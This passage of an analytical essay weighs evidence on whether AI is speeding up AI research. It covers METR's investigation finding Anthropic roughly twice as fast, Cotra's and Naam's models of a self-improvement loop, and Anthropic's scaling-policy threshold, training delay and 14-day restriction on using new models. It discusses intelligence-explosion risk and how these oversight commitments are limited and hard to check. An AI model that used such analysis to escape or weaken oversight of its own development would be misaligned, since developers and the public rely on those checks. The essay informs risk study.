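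He could get such a result if, for example, research output depended on the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else fixed. Eight times as much code would then double the output. But this assumes that more code can partly make up for a lack of other things, such as good judgement about what to test. Narayanan's division of software work, which makes no such assumption, allows a gain of at most 50 per cent. The assumption about quality may be weaker still, since AI tends to write long programs, and the extra length doesn't mean more research has been done.

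Researchers' own impressions are even less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

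Newer AI models seem to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but its follow-up trial could not measure by how much. Some programmers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they didn't want to do the work without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most.

OpenAI's figures come from real research tasks at the company. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and recorded how often its models completed them without human help. According to Naam, the models succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take about 15 minutes, and that length was much the same in July as over the first seven months of the year.

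Naam compares this with the length of programming task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time in METR's tests. He uses the best models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate that length at about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which are 16 and 44 times OpenAI's internal figure. He admits that the tasks are different, but the gap is so wide that benchmarks are probably a poor guide to how much research an AI can do alone.

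An 80 per cent success rate is a higher standard than some uses require. An assistant that succeeds half the time may save a company a lot of work if its results are easy to check. Reliability would matter much more in a loop with no people in it. If each of twenty steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all twenty succeed in only about 1 per cent of attempts, unless the AI can notice and repair its own mistakes.

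In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their essay about the study "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two projects are a very small sample, and both models have since had successors. But the study is one of the few tests in which people outside the AI companies judged whole pieces of research.

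The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the remaining gap to close quickly. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever computers can check its answers and it can practice thousands of times, as in programming contests and well-defined mathematics. He thinks AI research has the same properties. He also expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop.

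Some parts of AI research fit this description, such as making a training program run faster, which a computer can time. Choosing which question is worth months of computing on expensive chips is harder to practise, because the answer takes a long time to arrive and nobody can repeat the choice thousands of times. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do the engineering but could not produce research that experts would accept. This is roughly where one would expect a system trained on checkable tasks to fail.

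### Whether progress has sped up again

The public record shows fast, steady progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year.

A constant number of points a year can represent fast growth, depending on the scale. By Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam cites, five extra points on the index correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete. At 14 points a year, that length doubles about every four months. Steady growth on the index is therefore like the middle row of the table, where each doubling takes the same time.

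But this doesn't show that p is zero, because companies have also been buying far more chips and hiring more people every year. If progress is only steady while effort grows rapidly, ideas are probably getting harder to find, and progress would slow if the extra money stopped.

Measurements of task length are harder to interpret. METR originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months, but in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been spending very little on this method and could increase that spending quickly. The post predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's tests can't show whether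 this prediction is right, because the best models have reached 16 hours and METR considers results above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

By the spring of 2026 some people suspected that a new acceleration had begun at Anthropic. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the previous trend, which put it about five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single model, and its score might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

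### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR looked into this from inside the company. From mid-August to late October 2026 its researchers examined Anthropic's data, including the scores of models it had not released, and interviewed its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On AECI the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

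This investigation contradicted Todd's explanation. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a single breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but none of these could explain why it had lasted so long. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

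That percentage is a share of the increase in speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI makes it roughly 60 per cent faster than it would otherwise be. Even if METR's guess is right, people and chips would still account for most of the progress.

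The public index may have missed the acceleration because it includes only models that outsiders can use. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at released models can see one jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. METR's calculation includes three newer models that Anthropic had not released. The indexes could also differ because Epoch's trend tracks the best model from any company, while AECI tracks only Anthropic's models. Anthropic's trend could steepen if the company overtook its rivals, even if the whole field moved no faster.

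The estimates published during the autumn rose each time. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. These are successive estimates of one change, each made with more data, so the rise doesn't show that progress was getting faster by the month. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included the unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

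METR listed several reasons its own figure might be wrong. In their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani explain that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and not to the "messy" tasks that make up much of real work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better than it was. On the other hand, Anthropic may soon automate more of its research and speed up further.

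Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including most of the reasoning behind the figure of 80 per cent. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but thought it hard to say by how much.

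METR's findings are still better evidence than a company's description of itself. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The team is therefore less likely to have read an acceleration into ambiguous data because it wanted to find one. However, Anthropic supplied the underlying scores about itself, and nobody has done a similar study of its rivals.

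### What twice the speed implies

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it is the most important news about the risks of AI in a couple of years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from twice the speed to how much AI must be helping each researcher:

1. Capability depends on both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to make up the whole difference, so they must arrive 2 to 3 times as fast.
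2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments hasn't sped up, the amount of research labour must rise by the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months of this, the increase in labour has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

The range in her first step depends on how much better methods and more computing power each contributed to past progress. If each supplied half, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress, since 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. Cotra used a wider range because she was unsure how much of the acceleration came from AI.

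She found it striking that 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls, those with access to the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. The agreement is less impressive because there is no reason to trust either number by itself.

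Cotra worries that better models could make researchers faster still, and that those researchers could then produce even better models. A naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. METR had seen no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

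Yet if ten times as much research labour only doubles the pace, as Cotra calculates, most of the extra labour is going into waiting for experiments and searching for ideas that are harder to find. To double the pace again with the same number of chips, AI would have to multiply the labour by at least another ten. The value of p was meant to show whether the new models can do this.

Naam doubted that they could. In September he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a loop of strength 1, each gain leads, through better AI research, to another gain of the same size. By his estimate, the present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. A gain of 10 points would then help AI improve itself by another 1 to 2 points, then by a tenth to a fifth of that, and so on, for a total of about 11 to 12.5 points.

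According to Noahpinion, part of Naam's case was that nobody could yet see progress accelerating. METR's report, published two months later, has weakened that part, at least for Anthropic. It has not affected OpenAI's figures on how rarely its models finish long research tasks alone. Naam warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from AI companies' spending. As Noahpinion summarises their argument, progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement to the data and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth model, this is evidence about the loss, and it is hard to dispute. But their data come mostly from years when people did the research, so they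 are much weaker evidence about the gain once AI does it.

This evidence doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's scores as a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A single increase in slope is equally consistent with a lasting improvement in tools and the start of an intelligence explosion. Researchers need to see whether the line steepens again to tell the two apart.

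The growth model suggests roughly when measurements could show how strong the loop is. With p = 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, the pace of progress doubles after about 10 months and again about 5 months later. If Anthropic were on this path, anyone repeating METR's study in mid-2027 should find progress at well over four times the old rate. If they find it still at about twice the old rate, the loop is much weaker than Cotra fears. These dates depend on the example's assumptions, but the two results differ enough that even rough measurements could distinguish them.

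### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already defined a point at which AI-assisted research would require stronger safety measures. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, the company reaches that point if it makes two years of normal progress in one year. AI must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The last condition is close to the definition of an intelligence explosion.

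Anthropic changed its mind about the threshold within three months. In August it reported that research had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR replied in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

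On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. As Zinner explains, the two statements are compatible because the one in the system card concerns a single model and the one in the prospectus concerns a forecast.

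Zinner also gives the best argument for relying on a forecast. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them will act too late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in time. But it hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when, and METR lists forecasts of future models' scores among the material it could not publish. The determination makes sense as a precaution, but it adds little to METR's report as evidence that an explosion has begun.

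Amodei was more cautious in an essay on 30 November, writing that AI cannot yet build its own successor, "but it may be capable of it in ...". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Anthropic responded by postponing the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later ones more capable. Safety work is exempt, and the commentary points out that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work and that nobody outside the company can check.

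If Anthropic kept to the rule, each generation would take at least two weeks, so there could be at most 26 a year. That limit would prevent growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but 26 generations would still be far more than any AI company has produced in a year.
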